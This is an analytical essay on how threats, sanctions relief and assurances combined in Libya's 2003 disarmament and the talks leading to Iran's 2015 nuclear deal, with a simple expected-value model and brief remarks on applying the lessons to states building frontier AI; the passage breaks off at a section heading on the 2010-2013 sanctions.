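# Libya's 2003 disarmament and Iran's 2015 nuclear deal: sanctions combined with inducements, and what they imply for a state building frontier AI

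## How do threats, offers and promises work together in sanctions bargaining?

After years under sanctions, Libya in 2003 and Iran in 2015 agreed to give up or limit their nuclear programmes in return for sanctions relief and a way back into world trade. Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and let international inspectors in. Iran's agreement of July 2015 with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China let it keep a nuclear programme under tighter limits and closer inspection. In 2011 American and British air power helped topple Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi, and in 2018 the United States withdrew from the agreement with Iran.

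Governments may one day face a similar problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Suppose a group of states agreed to limit such systems and one state kept building them outside the agreement. Whether sanctions and offers together could get it to stop depends partly on why governments give in to pressure, and the strength of the threat explains less of this than one might expect.

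### Sanctions, offers and assurances

Sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that some states (the enforcing states) use to try to change the conduct of another (the target state). The UN Security Council can make them binding on every UN member, as it did in 1977 with an arms embargo on South Africa. A single state can also impose sanctions under its own law, as the US Congress did against South Africa with the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986. Secondary sanctions are penalties on foreign firms and banks that do business with the target state. For instance, a bank in Frankfurt that handles payments for Iranian oil may lose access to the US dollar even if it has broken no German law. Enforcing states use these penalties to stop the target from finding new partners to replace its lost trade.

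An inducement is a benefit that the enforcing states offer in return for restraint, such as the two power reactors that an American-led consortium was to build for North Korea under a 1994 agreement. Sanctions relief is the suspension or ending of sanctions, such as the release of oil revenue frozen by foreign banks. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025), a study of four nuclear disputes, treats relief as the end of a punishment, though writers on diplomacy often count it as another inducement. The distinction matters because a government that doubts a promise of relief fears that it will give up its programme and still be punished, while one that doubts a promise of new trade fears missing a gain.

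Pauly calls the promise to withhold or end the punishment coercive assurance: "If you comply, I will not carry out my threat." Any threat meant to change behaviour contains such a promise, spoken or not. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro quote the strategist Thomas Schelling, who held that the warning "One more step and I shoot" needs the unspoken assurance "And if you stop I won't." Pauly also gives an example of a threat without this assurance. Asked in 2003 what Iran should learn from the invasion of Iraq, a senior American official replied, "Take a number." The official did not say what Iran's leaders could do to avoid being next.

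A security guarantee is narrower than coercive assurance. It is a formal pledge not to attack a state, or to defend it, as in the mutual-defence clause of NATO's founding treaty. The United States gave no binding guarantee of this sort to Libya in 2003 or Iran in 2015, and any confidence they had in American restraint rested on less formal assurances.

### The target's choice in numbers

According to Pauly, a government under threat weighs the value of what it would give up, the size of the punishment, the chance of being punished if it defies the threat, the chance of being punished even if it complies, and the value and reliability of any reward. Pauly does not give a formula, but a simple expected-value calculation combines these factors.

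A government that defies keeps its programme, which is worth V to it, and suffers a punishment of cost C with probability p. Its expected result is V − pC. A government that complies loses the programme, receives an inducement of value I with probability r, and still suffers the punishment with probability q. Its expected result is rI − qC. Complying is the better choice when rI − qC is larger than V − pC, which rearranges to:

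rI + (p − q)C > V

The numbers below are illustrative. In every row, the punishment does the target 10 units of harm and the programme is worth 6 units to it, so the target complies only if the left side of the formula exceeds 6.

| Situation | p | q | rI | Left side | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, no inducement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | defies |
| Threat becomes certain | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | defies |
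| Assurance becomes more believable | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 7 | complies |
| Inducement of 4, with a 0.75 chance of delivery | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3 | 7 | complies |
| Harsher threat damages the assurance | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0 | 3 | defies |

At the starting point the threat is already very believable, so making it certain adds only 1. Strengthening the assurance can add more. Without an inducement, p must exceed q by more than V divided by C, which is 0.6 here. Even a threat that the target regards as certain will therefore fail unless the target puts its chance of punishment after compliance below 0.4.

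A heavier punishment can make up for some distrust. If C rises from 10 to 16 and nothing else changes, the left side is 6.4 and the target gives way. This fits Pauly's remark that governments accept a larger risk of betrayal to escape a worse penalty. But if p and q are equal, the term (p − q)C is zero however large C becomes. The target would then give way only for an inducement worth more than the programme itself, which would be a purchase rather than coercion.

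The formula also covers sanctions already in force. In that case, p is the chance that they continue if the target defies, and q is the chance that they continue if it complies. Relief therefore lowers q and does not belong in I. Counting it in both would make an offer look better than it is.

Jentleson and Whytock, in *Who “Won” Libya?*, compare costs and benefits in much the same way, but without algebra, and add three criteria for a sound strategy. Proportionality means that the demand must fit the limited means available. Demanding that a regime surrender power fails this test, since hardly any penalty short of war will outweigh V when V is the regime's own survival. Reciprocity means that concessions and rewards are clearly linked, so that neither side can get what it wants without giving something in return. Coercive credibility means that refusal has believable consequences. Jentleson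 and Whytock also argue that elites in the target state may either shield the leadership from economic pressure or pass it on. C should therefore be the cost felt by the people who decide, which can be much smaller than the cost to the country.

The probabilities in this formula are the beliefs of a few leaders, and no outsider can measure them. The formula also simplifies by treating the target as indifferent to risk and compliance as all or nothing, though real governments often concede a part. It has no separate term for the target's fear that giving way once will leave it weaker, or make it look easy to pressure, when the next demand arrives.

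### The assurance dilemma

The last row of the table shows what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, a theory he also sets out in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable. Troops on a border show resolve, but an invasion would also need them. A sanctions law that a legislature has passed by a wide margin is a serious threat partly because the president cannot easily lift it. In the example, the harsher threat raises p by 0.1, to 1, and q by 0.2, to 0.7, so the left side falls from 4 to 3. A harsher threat should raise C as well, but at those values of p and q the punishment would have to double, from 10 to 20, just to make the target indifferent.

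Cebul and colleagues tested part of this reasoning in a survey experiment. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to react to a hypothetical dispute with China, and varied China's power and its record of restraint. Respondents were more willing to accept China's demands when both the threat and the assurance were credible. Greater Chinese power made the threats more believable and the assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. The respondents were members of the public with no programme to lose, so the experiment is better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how much it influences a government.

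States sometimes punish a target that has complied because their demand was never sincere, or because the punishment is meant for another audience. After Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even once the crew's release was secure, as a lesson to others. But even when the enforcing state sincerely intends to spare a target that complies, the target can have good reason to doubt it. Pauly gives three such reasons and a remedy for each.

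Enforcing states often make several demands at once. South Africa in the 1980s faced pressure over both its nuclear programme and apartheid, and its leaders concluded that a nuclear concession would bring no relief because apartheid would keep the sanctions in place. In the formula's terms, q was about as high as p. An enforcing state can address this by tying each demand to a separate punishment, so that a state which meets one demand escapes some of the punishment. The Reagan administration tried this until Congress passed its comprehensive sanctions. Separating the demands is politically difficult at home because each has its supporters. Pauly argues that this difficulty makes separation informative, because a government bent on punishment has little reason to take it on.

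Having several punishers can be as much of a problem as having several demands. A coalition makes sanctions more severe, but each member may be able to go on punishing after the others have stopped. In Pauly's oldest example, the British surrender of Fort William Henry in 1757, the French commander agreed to let the garrison leave. His Native allies, who had travelled hundreds of miles for plunder and felt cheated of it, attacked the retreating column. A person, institution or state that can wreck a bargain in this way is called a spoiler. Modern spoilers include legislatures, such as the US Congress, which passed a law in 2017 restricting the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia. Enforcing states can restrain spoilers by offering them something in return for their consent, or by keeping them out of secret talks until the bargain exists, because a deal is easier to prevent than to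 undo.

A government that admits to a secret programme may also incriminate itself, revealing more than its opponents knew and prompting new demands. According to Pauly, Iraq in the 1990s admitted roughly what it thought its enemies had already discovered. When that failed to satisfy them, Saddam Hussein told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. The enforcing states can address this problem by showing the target what they already know, so that a confession reveals nothing new. Doing so gives away something about how they found out.

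How well the history supports the theory depends on the available records. For South Africa and Iraq, Pauly can draw on internal documents and recordings that show what leaders said to one another. No one knows what happened to Libya's official archives after the 2011 civil war. Pauly concedes that where the target's own words are missing, his credibility ratings reflect the enforcing states' strategy more than the target's perceptions, which are what the theory is about.

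Scholars also disagree about how often assurances are necessary. In the formal model in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* (Kydd and McManus 2017), threats are widely useful, but assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. Pauly holds that some assurance is always necessary. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, since Pauly counts the promise implied in a threat as an assurance and objects that Kydd and McManus count only explicit promises. The formula suggests a middle position, in which q is low and further promises add little when a target already believes that complying will end the dispute.

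A promise of sanctions relief may also fail immediately, if sanctions stay in place after the target complies, or later, if they are lifted and then return after some years. Pauly expects governments to care most about the immediate risk, because a state that sees no prospect of relief has no reason to sign. The two sides can therefore reach a bargain even when both know it may not last.

### Nuclear programmes and frontier AI

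Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power reactors and to about 90 per cent for a weapon. Plants usually enrich uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders in which the heavier molecules of a uranium gas drift towards the wall. One centrifuge does very little enrichment, so plants link them together, often by the thousand.

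Of 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, seven are uranium-235. If one ignores losses, those seven sit among 175 atoms at 4 per cent enrichment and among about eight at 90 per cent. A plant that makes reactor fuel has thus already removed most of the unwanted atoms. This is why negotiators pay such attention to breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. (Turning the uranium into a working weapon takes longer.)

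Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, all members except the five recognised nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities. Libya and Iran had both joined the treaty, so the enforcing states could appeal to an obligation that each had accepted.

Frontier AI has no such treaty; as of late November 2026, no international agreement limiting its development was in force. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its own AI convention as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, and 21 parties had signed it by June. But the convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and by late October only the European Union had ratified it, which was not enough to bring it into force. Some governments do already restrict sales of AI chips, the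 specialised processors that companies use to train and run frontier systems. In November 2026, Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip that China could buy under an American licence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Ten states signed a declaration in November on protecting AI supply chains, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI. An American–Chinese mechanism for notifying each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational, according to the same report. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed days later that humans should remain involved in military decisions made with AI, but that no written statement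 after their talks mentioned this. Trump also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

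## What led Libya to give up its weapons programmes in 2003?

Muammar Qaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and began looking for a nuclear weapon within a year. At first he tried to buy one. According to Pauly, Libyan envoys approached China in 1970, Pakistan in 1977 and India in 1978, and none of them would sell. Libya also gave Pakistan's programme between $100 million and $500 million during the 1970s, and seems to have received only some scientific training in return. The Soviet Union supplied a small research reactor, but made Libya ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a condition. From 1978 to 1981 Libya imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger and declared only 1,000 tonnes to the IAEA.

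Qaddafi wanted nuclear weapons for prestige in the Arab world and to offset Israel's. He had plenty of oil money but few scientists. IAEA experts who visited around the end of the 1970s found expensive equipment idle because Libya lacked the staff to run it.

### Sanctions and the aim of removing Qaddafi

American pressure on Libya began over terrorism. In 1979 President Carter put the country on the first US list of state sponsors of terrorism, and in 1982 President Reagan banned imports of its crude oil. In January 1986 Reagan imposed comprehensive sanctions and froze Libyan assets in the United States. That April, Libyan-backed terrorists bombed a West Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers. Ten days later American aircraft bombed Libya and hit one of Qaddafi's homes.

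After that Qaddafi could hardly doubt American threats, but he had no reason to think that giving up his weapons would end them. Jentleson and Whytock argue that Reagan said he wanted to change Libyan policy, but his underlying aim was to remove Qaddafi. A CIA assessment of June 1984 had concluded that only Qaddafi's fall would change Libya's conduct for long. In the formula, the sanctions and air strikes raised both C and p, but q was about as high as p, because a government that wants its opponent gone will go on punishing him after he disarms. The strikes also raised V. Qaddafi now described the bomb as a defence, and in 1990 he said that nobody would think of attacking a Libya whose missiles could reach New York.

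The bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, on 21 December 1988 made a bargain harder to reach. It killed 270 people, 189 of them Americans, and the victims' families became a powerful lobby in Washington. In November 1991 the United States and Britain charged two Libyan intelligence agents with planting the bomb. The two governments demanded that Libya hand over the agents, accept responsibility for their actions, disclose what it knew, compensate the families and give up terrorism. Libya did not comply, and in 1992 the UN Security Council banned arms sales to the country and flights to and from it. In November 1993 the Council froze Libyan funds abroad and banned sales of some oil equipment to Libya.

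Scholars disagree about when Washington gave up on removing Qaddafi. Jentleson and Whytock point to early 1991, by which time the first President Bush had suspended a covert operation against him, and they note that the Lockerbie demands left room for him to stay in power. Pauly puts the change in 1998. Libya's leaders, whose beliefs matter most here, seem to have kept expecting Washington to try to remove him. Pauly draws on interviews that Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer held with Libyan officials in 2005. One official told her that Libya had tried to offer up its nuclear programme before the 1992 sanctions and had received a cool response. Another said that after the Lockerbie accusations officials feared an attempt to overthrow the regime and saw nothing to gain from disarming. Gary Hart, a former US senator whom Libya approached as a go-between in early 1992, found that the State Department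 would discuss nothing until Libya surrendered the suspects.

Libya kept buying equipment for its nuclear programme. Qaddafi had put Matuq Matuq, a trusted insider with no scientific training, in charge of the programme in 1989, and Matuq turned to the black market. His main supplier was A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear engineer who sold his country's centrifuge technology abroad. In 1997 Libya ordered 20 complete centrifuges from Khan and most of the parts for 200 more. They were an early design that Libya had refused to pay for in 1991 because it was outdated.

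Meanwhile the Libyan economy was in serious trouble. Jentleson and Whytock report that output fell by 30 per cent in 1993 and that growth averaged less than 1 per cent a year from 1992 to 1998. Inflation reached 50 per cent in 1994. In 2003 unemployment was 25 per cent, and Libya pumped half as much oil as it had at its peak in the 1970s. Lower world oil prices and Qaddafi's poor management of the economy were partly to blame, but sanctions also kept out the investment and equipment that the ageing oilfields needed, and that loss grew every year.

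The hardship had political effects. Army officers attempted a coup in 1993, and attacks by Islamist groups killed an estimated 600 people between 1995 and 1998. In the 1980s Qaddafi had withstood American sanctions by selling more oil to Europe; Italy's share of the oil rose from 19 to 33 per cent in seven years. But by the late 1990s, Jentleson and Whytock argue, economic pressure was affecting the regime itself.

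### Separating Lockerbie from the weapons

The coalition behind the UN sanctions was weakening too. In 1996 Congress passed secondary sanctions on foreign firms that invested heavily in Libyan oil, which angered European governments. The Arab League and the Organisation of African Unity wanted the UN measures lifted. Russia and Nelson Mandela, then South Africa's president, backed a compromise Qaddafi had proposed in 1992 to try the Lockerbie suspects in a neutral country. Madeleine Albright, then US secretary of state, later wrote that Washington began to consider other options as the sanctions became harder to keep in place. The offer that followed was made partly because support for the sanctions was fading.

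In August 1998 Britain and the United States proposed trying the two men before a Scottish court in the Netherlands. The Security Council would suspend its sanctions as soon as the men arrived there, and would lift them permanently once Libya had met the remaining Lockerbie demands. The separate American sanctions would stay until Libya dealt with its weapons programmes. Because each dispute now had its own sanctions, Libya could settle one without settling the other.

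Qaddafi suspected that the trial would become a way to attack his government. Mandela and the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, assured him that Britain and the United States had agreed not to question the suspects about other matters or use them to undermine the regime. The men arrived on 5 April 1999 and the Council suspended its sanctions. American sanctions remained in place, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) notes. According to St. John, the American diplomat Ronald Neumann publicly listed Libya's Lockerbie obligations that July, then in November credited Libya with progress on terrorism and named its missiles and weapons of mass destruction (WMD) as another dispute.

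Secret talks between the three governments began in May 1999. Martin Indyk, who led the American side, later said that the Libyans offered to negotiate over their chemical weapons programme at the first meeting, and that he told them Lockerbie had to come first. The United States broke off the talks during the 2000 election campaign for fear of leaks. Flynt Leverett, who was then on the State Department's policy planning staff, writes in *Why Libya Gave Up on the Bomb* (2004) that the new Bush administration gave Libya a "script" in 2001 of what it had to do and say about Lockerbie. He writes that the Americans also told Libya it would get only a permanent end to the UN sanctions in return. In August 2003 Libya agreed to pay the victims' families $2.7 billion. The Security Council lifted its sanctions in September, with the United States abstaining because of Libya's weapons programmes and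 its history of terrorism, according to the Arms Control Association.

By then Libya had twice met a demand and received the relief attached to it, yet in the same years it made its largest nuclear purchase. In late 2001 or early 2002 Matuq paid Khan between $100 million and $200 million for a complete enrichment plant with 10,000 second-generation centrifuges, which Khan was supposed to finish by June 2003. The price included installation, training, a Chinese warhead design, and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges spin. The suspension of UN sanctions may have made such buying easier, as American intelligence reports claimed at the time.

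Libya placed this order when American threats were becoming more direct. Its foreign minister, Abdul Rahman Shalgham, recalled President Bush warning Libya in 2001, through Algeria's president, that he would destroy its weapons if it did not get rid of them itself. William Burns, the American diplomat who led the talks from October 2001, was milder. He repeated that US sanctions would end only if Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical programmes, but added that Washington had no interest in changing the regime. In his memoir, which Pauly quotes, Burns remembers his counterparts as "nervous about hidden agendas". Pauly thinks Qaddafi was exploring a deal while building a bomb in case the deal fell through.

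### The secret talks of 2003

Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote to Qaddafi in October 2002 to propose talks about the weapons. In March 2003 Qaddafi's son Seif al-Islam and his intelligence chief, Musa Kusa, told MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, that Libya wanted to "clear the air", and asked it to bring in the Americans. In *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (2017), William Tobey, who had served on Bush's National Security Council staff, reconstructed the talks from interviews with nine former officials. He reports that an MI6 officer flew to Washington with the message on 20 March, as the invasion of Iraq began. Within a week Bush and Blair had agreed at Camp David to test the offer through their intelligence services. Stephen Kappes of the CIA and Mark Allen of MI6 took charge.

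Three meetings in Europe between April and August made little progress. Kusa eventually made clear that Libya had broken most of its arms control commitments and suggested that it would give up the programmes. He wanted a sign of good faith first and said nothing about verification. The Libyans also asked for non-aggression pacts and other security guarantees. The Americans and British refused to guarantee anything until Libya had disarmed. Bush allowed Kappes to promise only that Libya could return to "the family of nations" after complete and verified disarmament.

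Qaddafi feared a trap. "They will laugh at us and document that we have WMD," he told Shalgham, adding that the same people had implicated Saddam Hussein. The Libyans also doubted that two intelligence officers could speak for their governments, so the British sent a senior diplomat with a letter from Blair promising that both governments would respond positively if Libya disarmed.

Bush kept the talks from most of his own administration. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, heard of them only in September. John Bolton, who ran arms control at the State Department and had wanted Libya named in Bush's "axis of evil" speech, heard of them only after the announcement. Washington did not tell Israel either. Shortly before the first meeting, Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, walked into the breakfast room of the Geneva hotel where Kappes was waiting. Kappes's British colleague hurried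 to direct the Libyans to another floor.

In early September Qaddafi received Kappes and Allen in Tripoli, in an office that American aircraft had bombed in 1986. He began with 15 minutes of abuse, then said he wanted to "clean the file", but he angrily denied having the weapons. He objected when they raised inspections, though he said "visits" by technical experts might be acceptable.

By then the CIA had informants inside Khan's network. That autumn it learned that a German-owned ship, the BBC China, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. With German and Italian consent, the ship put in at the Italian port of Taranto on 3 October, and officials removed five large containers listed on the manifest as "used machine parts". Bolton, who knew of the seizure but not of the talks, planned a press conference. CIA director George Tenet stopped him from speaking out because Bush and Blair had decided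 to use the evidence privately. Allen showed it to the Libyans on 7 October, and Kappes reportedly likened Kusa to a drowning man and himself to a lifeguard.

The Libyans said that people who knew nothing of the talks had arranged the shipment before the talks began. They now agreed to let specialists in, and an American and British team visited from 19 to 29 October. The team's hosts did not know who had authorised the visit, and some suspected that Qaddafi was testing their loyalty. The team learned a good deal about missiles and chemical weapons, at one point packing its bags to force an answer, but the Libyans still insisted that their nuclear work was for electricity. During the visit Qaddafi summoned Kappes and asked whether Bush would keep his commitments if Libya disarmed. Kappes said that Bush would, and warned Qaddafi about what might follow if Bush felt that Libya had not kept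 its word.

On 20 November, at a hotel in the Cotswolds, Kappes gave Kusa a recording of Khan and Matuq discussing centrifuges in Casablanca in February 2002. He remarked that in other circumstances Powell might have talked about such material at the UN, as he had about Iraq before the invasion. Kappes then delivered a message from Bush to Qaddafi expressing a "personal desire for friendship". The Libyans agreed to a second visit, which ran from 1 to 12 December. This time they admitted to a nuclear weapons programme and handed over the warhead designs. They also acknowledged 25 tons of mustard agent and some nerve agent.

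American troops captured Saddam Hussein near Tikrit on 13 December. Qaddafi then hesitated again, and the Libyans suggested postponing the announcement and asked for assurances that the United States would not try to remove him. At talks in London on 16 December, the Libyans presented a draft that did not mention any banned weapons. After six hours they accepted specific wording on each type of weapon.

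Blair then telephoned Qaddafi, almost certainly on 18 December. McSmith (2003) wrote in *Thinking the unthinkable*, three days after the event, that the two men had spoken on Thursday afternoon, which was the 18th. The following February, a Downing Street spokesman gave UPI (2004) the same date. Pauly gives the 18th in a table but the 17th in his text, citing Tobey. In Tobey's 2017 account, however, the negotiators flew home on the 17th and Blair called at about noon the next day.

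On the telephone, Qaddafi said he did not want to look as if he had given in to Washington, and he feared that the United States would attack once he admitted having the weapons. Blair promised that the British and American governments would respond positively if Libya was explicit about its programmes and its decision to end them. After several drafts, Shalgham made the announcement on the evening of 19 December, and Qaddafi endorsed it in a single written sentence.

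Libya promised to eliminate its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, along with its missiles that could carry a 500-kilogram payload more than 300 kilometres, and agreed to immediate inspections. Blair said that Libya was now entitled to rejoin the international community, and Bush said that its good faith would be returned, but neither gave it a binding security guarantee.

### Why did Qaddafi agree?

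Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, credited the war in Iraq. During the 2004 election campaign Cheney often pointed out that Qaddafi had gone public five days after American troops captured Saddam. But the second team of specialists had finished its work the day before the capture, and news of the capture made Qaddafi ask for a delay. Richard Armitage, Bush's deputy secretary of state, said that the capture had nothing to do with the decision.

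The invasion itself is harder to dismiss as a cause. Leverett objects that the Libyans made their approach before the war started, but by mid-March American and British forces were in Kuwait preparing to attack, and the Libyan government must have known. That month Qaddafi told the French newspaper *Le Figaro* that it would soon be clear whether Iran, Saudi Arabia or Libya was also a target. Kappes thought that the rapid defeat of the Taliban in 2001 had deeply impressed the Libyans. Iran also suspended enrichment in October 2003, when American troops were on two of its borders, and Pauly concedes that his theory does not explain this.

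But the threats after September 2001 had not stopped Libya from buying a plant with 10,000 centrifuges, and nine months passed between the invasion of Iraq and Libya's announcement. Qaddafi may have been afraid enough to negotiate but still unwilling to confess, because he thought a confession might provoke an attack.

Leverett credits sanctions and patient diplomacy. The best evidence is that Libya had tried to trade away weapons programmes in 1992 and 1999, well before the Iraq war. It needed foreign investment to repair its oil industry, and Kappes himself told Bush that this was one of Libya's reasons for talking. Libya's prime minister, Shukri Ghanem, said the government had acted after studying the country's future. Burns thought the war was part of the reason, but perhaps not the decisive part.

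Jentleson and Whytock take a broader view than Leverett. They think Washington succeeded once it combined credible threats with a limited demand and a clear reward, when troubles at home had made Qaddafi easier to pressure. On this view, force mattered, but it had failed in the 1980s when Washington's aim was to remove him.

Economic pressure does not explain the timing well. Libya's economy was at its worst in the early 1990s, and the pressure was easing when Libya gave way, because the UN had lifted its sanctions three months earlier. The remaining American sanctions mattered a great deal, since only Washington could let American oil companies and technology back in, but Qaddafi had lived with them for 17 years while buying centrifuges. Glen Rangwala, a weapons specialist at Cambridge whose comments appeared alongside McSmith's report, suspected that the UN sanctions had strengthened Qaddafi's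 wish for a bomb.

It is also unclear how definite the American offer was. Leverett describes an explicit agreement that the US would end its sanctions in return for verified disarmament. Tobey writes that Bush would promise only a return to the community of nations. The two accounts are compatible if the Libyans remembered that Burns had directly tied the lifting of sanctions to the weapons when he spoke to them in 2001. The British promised more. The Acronym Institute's *Libya declares its intention to dismantle its Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) includes an edited Libyan account of the talks, in which Tripoli claimed that it could expect great economic benefits, places for its students at Western universities and the chance to obtain defensive weapons.

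Other scholars think that Qaddafi gave up very little. Braut-Hegghammer writes that his nuclear project "is better described as a plan than a program". The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that Libya struggled to assemble the equipment it bought. For example, a uranium conversion plant arrived from Japan in 1986 in pieces, without instructions, and stayed that way until 1998. In 2002 Libya had one working chain of nine centrifuges and two partly built chains of 19 and 64. It had tested its centrifuges without uranium in them.

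Pauly answers that Qaddafi's own opinion of the programme is what counts, and that his spending shows he believed in it. Libyan leaders thought in 2003 that they were a few years from a weapon. In late 2001 the CIA had moved its estimate of the earliest date Libya could have one from 2015 to 2007, though later reviewers judged that it had overestimated Libya's abilities. When American and British teams cleared out the programme in early 2004, they removed two tons of uranium hexafluoride and parts for thousands of centrifuges, which was well short of a bomb but not worthless.

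This answer explains the years before October 2003 better than the weeks after. Once the CIA had shown that it had inside knowledge of Khan's network, Libya could not count on getting the rest of its equipment, so the programme was worth less to Qaddafi. Tobey believes the quality of the intelligence probably convinced the Libyans that they could not have succeeded.

Pauly reads the same episode as evidence that Qaddafi gave way only when a believable threat came with a believable assurance. American threats grew more alarming after September 2001, in March 2003 and again with Saddam's capture, and each time Qaddafi either kept buying or asked for reassurance. He gave way when the enforcing states showed restraint. They could have used the BBC China to justify an attack, but instead told him about it in private. Seif al-Islam later said that this had shown his father they were dealing with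 "friends and sincere people". The disclosure also meant that a confession would tell the Americans little they did not already know.

The seizure did several things at once, so it is hard to tell which of them changed Libya's behaviour. In the earlier example, the target defied at first because the left side of the formula came to 4 and its programme was worth 6. If losing a shipment cut the programme's value to 3, the target would comply out of discouragement. If the quiet handling of the affair instead made the assurance more believable, the target would comply because it felt reassured. Libya let the specialists in after the seizure, but that alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Kappes's remark about Powell and the UN makes the cause even harder to identify, because it also reminded the Libyans of what could happen if they refused.

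The final week is better evidence for Pauly's argument. By 16 December the Libyans had disclosed most of the nuclear programme, and their supplier was already compromised. Qaddafi still wanted to know whether he would be next. Blair gave him an answer, and the announcement followed a day later. One could still argue that Qaddafi had already told the Americans too much to turn back, which is how Tenet saw the Libyans' position from late November.

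Libya's own explanation also supports Pauly. In an account reproduced by the Acronym Institute, the Libyan side wrote that the Lockerbie settlement had convinced it that the Americans and British had no "secret agenda" against it, which encouraged it to take up the other issues. By this account, the settlement of 1998 to 2003 mattered more than the interception of the BBC China. But Qaddafi had just told Blair that he did not want to look as if he had surrendered, so his government had good reason to attribute the decision to trust rather than fear.

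Most of the other testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. Indyk and Leverett praise diplomacy they took part in. Tobey, who served in the Bush administration and wrote in a CIA journal, gives much of the credit to intelligence. The nine officials he interviewed were American, British or from the IAEA. Even two CIA men disagree about the seizure of the ship BBC China. Tenet wrote that Bush's new programme for intercepting illicit cargoes had almost nothing to do with it, while Kappes called the programme the reason they could get the ship into harbour.

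The evidence from the Libyan side consists of Braut-Hegghammer's interviews, a few recollections from Shalgham, and statements by Seif al-Islam, who spoke after the deal as his father's likely heir. Tobey gives two versions of Seif's explanation of the BBC China interception. In an earlier account, which Pauly quotes, the enforcing states' discretion provided coercive assurance by persuading Qaddafi that they were not looking for a pretext for war. In Tobey's 2017 article, it spared his pride by persuading him that they did not mean to humiliate him.

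After Qaddafi fell in 2011, British journalists found a Libyan transcript of the Cotswolds meeting that records, in Arabic, what Kappes told Kusa. No similar record has surfaced of what Qaddafi said when Kusa reported back.

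## What led Iran to accept nuclear limits between 2012 and 2015?

Iran's nuclear programme lapsed after the 1979 revolution because the new supreme leader, Ruhollah Khomeini, considered nuclear weapons un-Islamic. Saddam Hussein then invaded Iran and used chemical weapons on its troops, and the leadership came to see a bomb as a deterrent. In 1987 Iran bought centrifuge designs and parts from A. Q. Khan, a decade before Libya ordered its 20 machines. In 1999 or early 2000 Iran began a secret project, the AMAD Plan, to build five nuclear warheads. It planned to test a device by 2003.

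In August 2002 satellite images exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran. American sanctions had by then been in place for more than 20 years without stopping the programme. President Clinton had banned all US trade with the country, and the 1996 law that angered European governments over Libya also covered Iranian oil.

### Offers that failed, 2003 to 2011

Iran suspended enrichment in October 2003 and promised to accept stricter inspections. That autumn its leaders also secretly halted the AMAD Plan, their nuclear weapons programme. They had good reason to be afraid. American forces had beaten the Iraqi army in three weeks, and Bush had justified the invasion by citing a weapons programme that, unlike Iran's, turned out not to exist.

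Nobody had offered Iran an assurance in return. Iran had reportedly sent Washington a letter proposing talks on its nuclear programme and regional security, in which its first request was that the United States stop supporting a change of Iran's political system. Washington did not reply.

The halt was only partial. Some advisers urged Ali Khamenei, Khomeini's successor, to make concessions, while others urged him to race for a bomb, and he chose a course between them. Iranian files that Israeli agents stole in 2018 show that Iran continued some of its weapons research openly, under civilian explanations, and hid the rest. The IAEA concluded that computer modelling of a nuclear explosive had continued until 2009. Iran had slowed the programme out of fear, without receiving assurances, but it kept the means to resume it.

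Britain, France and Germany led the talks that followed. In November 2004 Iran agreed to keep enrichment suspended while the two sides discussed trade and other benefits. The United States stayed out, and Bush insisted that Iran should never enrich, so a bargain with the Europeans left Washington free to keep punishing Iran. Meanwhile the threat of invasion faded as American troops in Iraq turned to fighting an insurgency. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who had made American hostility part of his campaign, became president in August 2005. Iran rejected the last European offer that month, and by January 2006 it was enriching again.

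The IAEA's governing board referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. That June the United States joined the Europeans, Russia and China in an offer that would eventually have let Iran enrich uranium on its own soil if it first suspended enrichment. But American officials refused to discuss a promise not to attack. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, said, "Security assurances are not on the table." Iran's chief negotiator, Ali Larijani, said that the United States still meant to overthrow his government. Pauly finds little evidence of any serious plan to do so, but the refusal gave Iran no reason to abandon that suspicion. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December, and Iran later turned down a second package of inducements.

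President Obama tried a friendlier approach in 2009, offering talks without preconditions and writing twice to Khamenei, who answered the first letter but not the proposal for talks. Then a disputed presidential election in June brought protests and a crackdown. That autumn the six powers proposed that Iran send much of its low-enriched uranium to Russia and receive fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. Ahmadinejad was interested, but he backed out after rivals at home called him weak. Sanctions had not yet hurt much, since Iran's economy was still growing by about 4 per cent a year. The government was also suppressing protests that year, so it is hard to say whether heavier sanctions would have changed the result.

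### The sanctions of 2010 to 2013

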